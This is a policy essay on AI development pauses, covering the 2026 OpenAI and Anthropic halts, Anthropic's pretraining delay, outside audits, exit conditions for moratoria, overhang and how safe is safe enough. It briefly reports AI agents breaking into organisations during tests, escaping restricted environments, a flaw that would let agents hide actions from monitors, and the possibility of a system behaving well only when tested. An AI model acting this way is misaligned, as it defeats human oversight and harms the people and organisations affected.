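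The total losses are hard to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, little for a company of its size. The lost time probably mattered more. According to Business Standard, OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively.

### Anthropic's earlier halts and the government's orders

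Anthropic's longest completed delay was to the release of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public and held back from February to June. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post sceptical of the company's motives.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. KTVU reports that Anthropic's staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

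The US government ordered some of the pauses. It invoked national security earlier in 2026 to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Both companies complied until the government reversed the orders. Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of its Claude Fable 5 model appears to be one of these cases.

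AFP describes the companies' compliance as voluntary, so they may not have tested whether the government could legally require the halts. These are the only halts in the table that someone outside the companies could end. Officials imposed and lifted them without a vote in Congress, as with the gain-of-function pauses.

### The delay announced on 30 November

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had acted on this by moving the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. The delay would be at least six weeks, but he gave no exact dates, so it could last up to three months even if pretraining starts in January as planned.

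In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow it down instead, and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic's delay is a moratorium in the ordinary sense, because the company has temporarily halted the pretraining of one model.

He said the two main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

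Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that they will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

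Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that safety and security work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

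The pauses also affect some finished models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today describes a narrower pause, with only some of these models delayed until Anthropic has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Customers can still use the models already on sale.

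None of this had changed by 3 December, when *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gave January as the starting date.

### How much the delay slows AI

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides some support for his view. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, they would improve about as much in six weeks as they did in twelve weeks the year before.

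Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will achieve much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he reports that in his group's model the pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Most of the work that leads to those capabilities is in Anthropic's other research, which continues.

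The 14-day wait could matter more than the pretraining delay, which happens once, because the wait recurs after every new model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group predicts that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These forecasts are very uncertain, but they don't contradict Amodei. A six-week delay could put a company behind its rivals in a close race but barely change when anyone builds a dangerous system.

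### What outsiders checked

Outside evaluators have examined both companies but have not published a check of whether either met its own condition for resuming work. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report.

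OpenAI cited its own testing as evidence for resuming. It said that its agents had found ways to reach the internet and that it had closed them. It also said it had found no route that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the failures, but there may still be routes that are harder to exploit, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

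METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, a month before Amodei's announcement. It was measuring how fast the company was improving its models, not auditing a pause. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could in principle see when pretraining starts and what a new model does in its first 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. But according to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

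It is unclear whether Anthropic delayed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence. The company told investors in the filing on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something. But the filing can't show how long the company would have waited without the safety concerns.

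The share price is little help in judging the cost or whether investors minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding it.

### Compared with earlier moratoria

The two completed OpenAI training pauses whose lengths are known were much shorter than any of the 21 moratoria compared earlier. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about nineteen times as long as the 11-day halt. Only the delay to Mythos, which held up a release and not the research, comes close to the historical cases.

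The companies have also kept more control over how their pauses end than most earlier researchers did. The biologists of 1974 stopped voluntarily too, but they asked a government agency to write the rules, and Cambridge left its review to residents with no stake in the experiments. The closest match is the H5N1 pause of 2012, which influenza researchers declared and ended themselves. But they stopped as a field, so no group could gain on another by ignoring the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped separately, while their rivals carried on.

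A pause of this kind is far more likely to end too early than to become permanent, because most of what keeps old restrictions in place is missing. Nobody has to win a vote to restart a training run. A halt of a few weeks is too short for engineers to move into other careers, as American reactor builders did, and the company loses ground to competitors every week it waits.

A pause may also have to be repeated. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work in July, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks by mid-August, and stopped work again in September. Pauses in gain-of-function research also recurred, though over thirteen years. In both cases, people resumed the work under new safeguards and later decided that the safeguards were not enough.

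Unlike OpenAI's training pauses, Anthropic's delay has an announced restart month. In 2012, influenza researchers also set an end date for their pause, then extended the pause when that date arrived. In January, Anthropic will have to choose whether to restart or extend its delay, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

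## Whether a wider pause on AI would end

Anthropic and OpenAI can restart their own training when they are satisfied with their safeguards. If governments stopped every developer, someone other than the developers would have to decide when work could resume. Some people fear that such a pause would continue for decades after it had served its purpose, while others expect it to collapse within a few years.

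### The case that it would not end

Matthew Barnett sorted past moratoria into two types because he wanted to know what would happen to a pause on AI. In 2023 he put the chance at between 10 and 50 per cent that society would impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that met two conditions:

- They would stop advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years longer than if governments had left developers alone.
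- They would have no fixed, predictable end date, though they might not last forever.

Barnett's estimate covers the whole sequence of events, including the decision to restrict AI at all, so the chance that a pause, once begun, would become indefinite must be higher. If the chance of any legal pause is 60 per cent, for example, the estimate's range implies a 17 to 83 per cent chance that the pause would become indefinite, which is consistent with almost any view on the question.

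He saw three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments might write one into law because people came to fear AI as they fear human cloning. They might declare a temporary pause and then extend it, as he thought Germany had done with its reactors in 2011. Or they might regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI even though it was legal; his example was American nuclear power. Both nuclear examples are weaker than he supposed, since Germany had already chosen a phase-out in 2002 and American reactor orders collapsed mainly for economic reasons. But the routes don't depend on those examples, and the Swiss crop moratorium, now on its fifth extension, illustrates the second route better.

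Barnett's main argument was that a pause would be hard to end if developers first had to prove a system safe. Many people worry that an AI will hide its intentions even when researchers examine it closely, and Barnett knew of no method that could rule this out. Without a breakthrough in interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model), he did not expect anyone to meet such a standard in six months, and he doubted that anyone could in decades. He thought that most advanced AI would probably turn out to be well behaved, so on his view safe systems might never meet the standard. He also expected people with other motives, such as protecting jobs, to join the campaign to keep the pause.

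He predicted that calls for regulation would grow as AI improved, and they have. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pressure for new restrictions is building in Washington. But most of the measures under discussion are much milder than the ones he had in mind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that a brief moratorium, presented as time for safety work to catch up, “calcifies into a de facto permaban”. Another is that governments pause too early, people decide the pause was pointless, and nobody is willing to pause again when it would help.

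Bostrom suggests two ways in which a delay could repeat itself. First, people tend to give far more weight to immediate costs than to distant ones, so when the date for launching superintelligence arrived, they might postpone it, and then do so again at the next date. Second, even if people are consistent, those in charge may always be young and healthy enough that waiting a few decades suits them, and their successors would then have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.

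The risk of permanence therefore depends on who imposes the pause:

- If the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up.
- A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than from officials dealing with a technical problem.
- An international prohibition carries the greatest risk, because if governments enforced it everywhere, there would be no place where development could continue.

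France's nuclear test in 1960 helped to end a moratorium on nuclear testing, and Britain's licensing of mitochondrial donation showed other countries that it could be done. Under a worldwide pause on AI, there would be no rival country breaking the rule and no neighbouring country trying the technology first.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

Barnett also thought that an indefinite pause would be terrible to live under. He estimated that the computing that about $1 million bought in 2023 might eventually be enough to train a system as capable as a person. Any country could then break the agreement and become very rich, much as tax havens profit by undercutting everyone else. Governments would also have to stop people from discovering better algorithms, which anyone with modest equipment can find and publish online. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that keeping a pause for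 more than a few decades would probably take a global police state.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied abandoned and resisted technologies for AI Impacts, replied that nothing like this had happened with other technologies. If someone in 1978 had learned that no new American reactor would be started and finished for the next 45 years, they might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. Instead, one industry stalled while the others carried on. He argued that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it doesn't usually reappear in another country. Money and talented people would leave AI during a long pause, which would slow the algorithmic progress that worried Barnett.

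Heninger is probably right that a pause of a few decades would not need a world government. But reactors are a weak test of this, because American utilities didn't want to build them and little enforcement was needed. A cheap way of training powerful AI would tempt far more people to break a pause. He also acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them, and that most of his evidence is about pauses of around fifty years, not a thousand.

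His reply makes an indefinite pause sound less frightening but also more likely. If ordinary laws are enough to sustain a pause, it will be easy to keep, and voters will feel less pressure to end it.

### A limited pause, or one that waits for agreement

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a large coalition of countries could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous AI systems for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, mainly by controlling the chips that training requires. He doubts it could do so for decades. He would rather require approval at each new level of capability, under standards developers can meet, than rely on a single pause in which researchers solve the problem once and for all.

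Carlsmith criticises some supporters of a pause for wanting to lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. During a pause, humanity is still exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. In his view, the decision to resume should depend on whether another year of waiting would remove more risk than it added.

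He also argues that an international pause could be hard to end because inspectors may need to know how a new system works to judge whether it is safe. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, as aviation authorities do. An international body would have staff from rival states, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach China. Both governments might want to approve the next system but be unable to agree on how to examine it. The recombinant DNA moratorium did not have this problem because the biologists at Asilomar could discuss their methods openly.

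Other people want a pause to last until there is agreement to lift it, however long that takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They hope people with enhanced intelligence could first work out how to build it safely, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade.

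If they are right about the danger, their position makes sense, because a pause that lasts fifty years too long does far less harm than one that ends a year too soon. Their position is much harder to defend if the risk is 10 per cent and falling. People therefore disagree about permanence largely because they disagree about the size of the risk, and better procedures for ending a pause would not settle that.

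### Why it might collapse early

National rivalry is the most obvious threat to a pause. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian report on Amodei's September essay, he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed more. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China as a condition of slowing down, and he is sceptical about a global agreement. On this view, a longer pause needs a longer lead, but the measures that protect the lead may make China less willing to join the pause.

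Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with recombinant DNA and argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The Boeing case is better evidence that a company under pressure will mislead its regulator than that it will break a moratorium. But a company could also end a pause too soon by misleading officials into believing it had met a condition for lifting the pause.

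More efficient training would weaken a pause even if every government meant to keep it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on it and they would have less computing power. AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Governments could respond by lowering the legal limit on computing power as algorithms improved, but each reduction would restrict more ordinary users and require more inspectors.

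A pause could survive rivalry between countries. Carlsmith uses an example to show that the AI race may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country believes that the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country should rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. If extinction is given a value of zero, the country would gain by breaking the pause only if it thought a world under its own leadership was more than 1.8 times as good as a shared one (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

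A pause between two such countries could be stable as long as each trusted the other to wait. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway, and President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

### Overhang

A pause might also lead to a dangerous surge in AI progress when it ended. If chips kept improving while developers were not allowed to train larger models, they would have much more computing power when the pause ended than when it began. This build-up of unused inputs is called overhang. It could produce several years of progress almost at once, leaving researchers little time to study each new generation of models. Barnett thought governments would foresee this and keep extending the pause to avoid it, so the pause would become harder to lift the longer it lasted.

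The size of the overhang would depend heavily on what the pause covered. Barnett wrote that the price of computing has halved every two to three years. At that rate, computing would be three to six times cheaper after five years. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, developers would need about 1/180 as much computing for the same result. A pause that stopped large training runs but let research on algorithms continue could create a far larger overhang than one that stopped both.

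AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for historical cases of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. An example had to show steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then a rapid return towards the old trend because the technology's main input had improved during the pause.

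No case fitted well. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which rose little until 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work but also led to the jet engine. Once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it did not quite reach the earlier trend. Progress in optical cables also stopped and then caught up, but a technical problem had stopped it, not an outside interruption. American alcohol prohibition ended completely in 1933, and people drank less afterwards than before it, which doesn't suggest that production had suddenly become cheaper.

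AI Impacts offers several explanations for why progress rarely surges after a ban. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that they expect the law to hold back, and the workers are slow to return. And if makers of the banned technology were major buyers of its main input, that input improves more slowly too. This could apply to AI companies, which are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, but hardly to the makers of record-breaking cars, who bought a negligible share of the world's jet engines.

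This is useful evidence against treating a surge as the normal result, but weaker evidence about a short pause that ends on time. If overhang is rare mainly because bans seldom end, we learn little from the search about what happens when one does. During a pause of six months, few engineers would change careers, and chip makers would keep selling to companies that run existing models. It is also hard to hold both fears about a pause strongly, since the industry decline that makes a long pause difficult to lift would also make a surge less likely.

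### Exit conditions in current proposals

The proposals now under discussion differ greatly in what would have to happen before work could resume.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
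| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Further progress towards superintelligence | When development no longer carries catastrophic risks |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to develop its own successor | After 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's blocking power, November 2026 | Training or use of models above certain levels of capability | When safeguards match the model's capabilities |
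| Altman and Brockman's limit, November 2026 | AI that is too far above human intelligence | As the limit changes |

The 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute requires both a scientific consensus on safety and public support before the pause could end. Scientists could in principle reach a consensus, although nobody has said how large a majority would count. Evidence alone may not produce public support. The organisers of the 2015 summit on germline editing also asked for both safety and broad agreement in society, and neither has come in the eleven years since. People who signed the 2025 statement because they never want superintelligence can accept a pause with no clear end, but those who want it built safely have no way of telling when the condition has been met.

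MIRI's draft treaty gives more detail about how to stop than about how to restart. Carlsmith describes it as aimed only at halting further progress, in a scenario where the United States and China both join willingly. He accepts that this may be the only arrangement simple enough to set up in an emergency, but thinks the lack of any process for approving later work is a serious flaw. California's nuclear waste law set a clearer exit condition than the draft does, and that condition has still not been met after fifty years.

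Amodei published his proposals on 30 November 2026, in the essay that announced Anthropic's own delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five principles for legislation. One is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. It would expire without anyone having to prove anything or win a vote. Another would let regulators block the training or use of a powerful model whose safeguards were inadequate. Developers could satisfy these graded rules one model at a time. Neither proposal is likely to become permanent by accident, although a regulator who never accepted any safeguards could turn the second into a ban.

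Critics worry more that Amodei's conditions would be too easy to meet. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume careful management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If that assumption is false, a company could follow every rule and still build something it could not control. Amodei does not want to leave the judgement to companies, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks only a law can ensure that most of them comply.

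Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied within hours. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A limit meant to change cannot easily become a permanent ban, but it may not restrain anyone if it rises whenever a company is ready to exceed it. It would also require measuring how much smarter a machine is than a person, which current tests were not designed to do.

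### How much risk to accept

All these conditions depend on an answer to how safe is safe enough. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives one for people who care only about the life expectancy of those now alive. In the model, people die at a rate m₀ each year without superintelligence and at a much lower rate m₁ with a safe one, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate s. Rearranging his result shows that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

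(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to an average of forty more years of life, and m₁ at 0.07 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 10.5 per cent, and the formula says to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 per cent. Carlsmith thinks that 2.5 per cent is too high and uses 0.75 per cent, the share of the world's population that dies each year. That lowers the answer to 6 per cent. (His figure is probably too low for this purpose, since at a constant 0.75 per cent people would live another 133 years on average.)

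Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would wait longer. Carlsmith estimates the existential risk from sources other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. If the risk from AI falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting is worthwhile until that risk reaches about 1 per cent.

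So three people who agree on every fact about AI could want to end the same pause at a risk of 19, 6 or 1 per cent. Most of the public would probably find even 1 per cent shocking. A government that adopted Bostrom's threshold might find it very hard to explain, and one that promised no risk at all could never lift the pause.

### What a safety test can show

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, regulators would need to know whether a system had met it. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom supposes that a system with a risk r of causing catastrophe passes a safety test with probability 1 − r. Suppose regulators think it equally likely that a system's risk is 10 per cent or 20 per cent. It would pass the test with a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. After one pass, the probability that it is the safer kind is:

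0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The regulators began at 50 per cent, so they have learned very little. If the system passes ten independent tests, the probability rises to:

0.9¹⁰ ÷ (0.9¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 0.76

It takes 25 passes in a row to reach 95 per cent. But a system with a true risk of 10 per cent would pass 25 times in a row only about 7 per cent of the time, so a rule requiring that record would keep out the safer system in more than nine cases out of ten. Regulators would have to allow some failures and run many more tests.

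The same tests are much better at detecting very dangerous systems. If a system's risk is either 10 or 95 per cent, a single pass raises the probability that it is the lower figure from 50 to 95 per cent. The tests could justify keeping a pause when a system is very dangerous, but they would help little in deciding when a fairly safe system had become safe enough.

The example simplifies Bostrom's model, in which developers run a new test only after they have cut the risk by another fifth. Ten such cuts would bring a 20 per cent risk down to about 2 per cent, and the safety work would then matter more than the test results. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the tests are independent. An AI that could recognise a test and behave well during it would pass every time, and regulators would learn no more from the hundredth pass than from the first. Barnett's doubt about proving safety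 rests on this possibility. Better interpretability could reduce that doubt, since researchers would not have to rely on behaviour alone.

### Compared with earlier technologies

The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem because they needed only a plan for containment and didn't have to measure the risk. AI developers also try to contain their systems, but OpenAI's agents got out of their restricted environments more than once in 2026. Unlike a weakened bacterium, an AI agent can look for ways around its containment.

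Demand for AI is much stronger than demand for most technologies that have stayed restricted. Bans on reproductive cloning lasted partly because hardly anyone wanted to clone a child. AI has paying customers, wealthy companies and governments behind it, and they would push to end a pause from the first day. Bostrom's model suggests that people who are old, ill or poor would also have reason to oppose a pause, because if they think only of themselves, they have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose if it goes wrong. Patients' organisations helped to keep research cloning legal in the United States, and they might campaign against a long pause on AI if they believed it was delaying cures.

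How hard people pushed to end a pause would depend on the available substitutes. Infertile couples could use IVF instead of cloning, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead of uranium. During a pause on AI, people could probably keep using existing models and narrower systems built for particular tasks. Anthony Aguirre proposes developing such narrower tools and giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. If Aguirre is right, a pause would be easier to bear and so more likely to last.

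The number of developers is small for now, as it was in molecular biology in 1974. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they rely on a chip supply chain with even fewer firms at its critical points, such as ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Having so few parties makes a pause easier to start and its end easier to negotiate. Falling training costs would change this within a few years, and hundreds of groups could become able to break a pause that began with a handful of companies.

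AI differs most from the biological cases in its military value. Governments may exempt national security work from a pause, and Bostrom warns that this would move development into secret programmes with less public oversight. A civilian pause could then last for years without stopping the most dangerous research. The American halt to nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, which shows that states can restrain themselves in a field with great military value. But other countries can detect most nuclear explosions from far away, and they could not detect a team improving algorithms in an office that way. The United States had also built a working arsenal before it stopped testing. A country with the best AI might also accept a freeze, but its rivals would be agreeing to stay behind.
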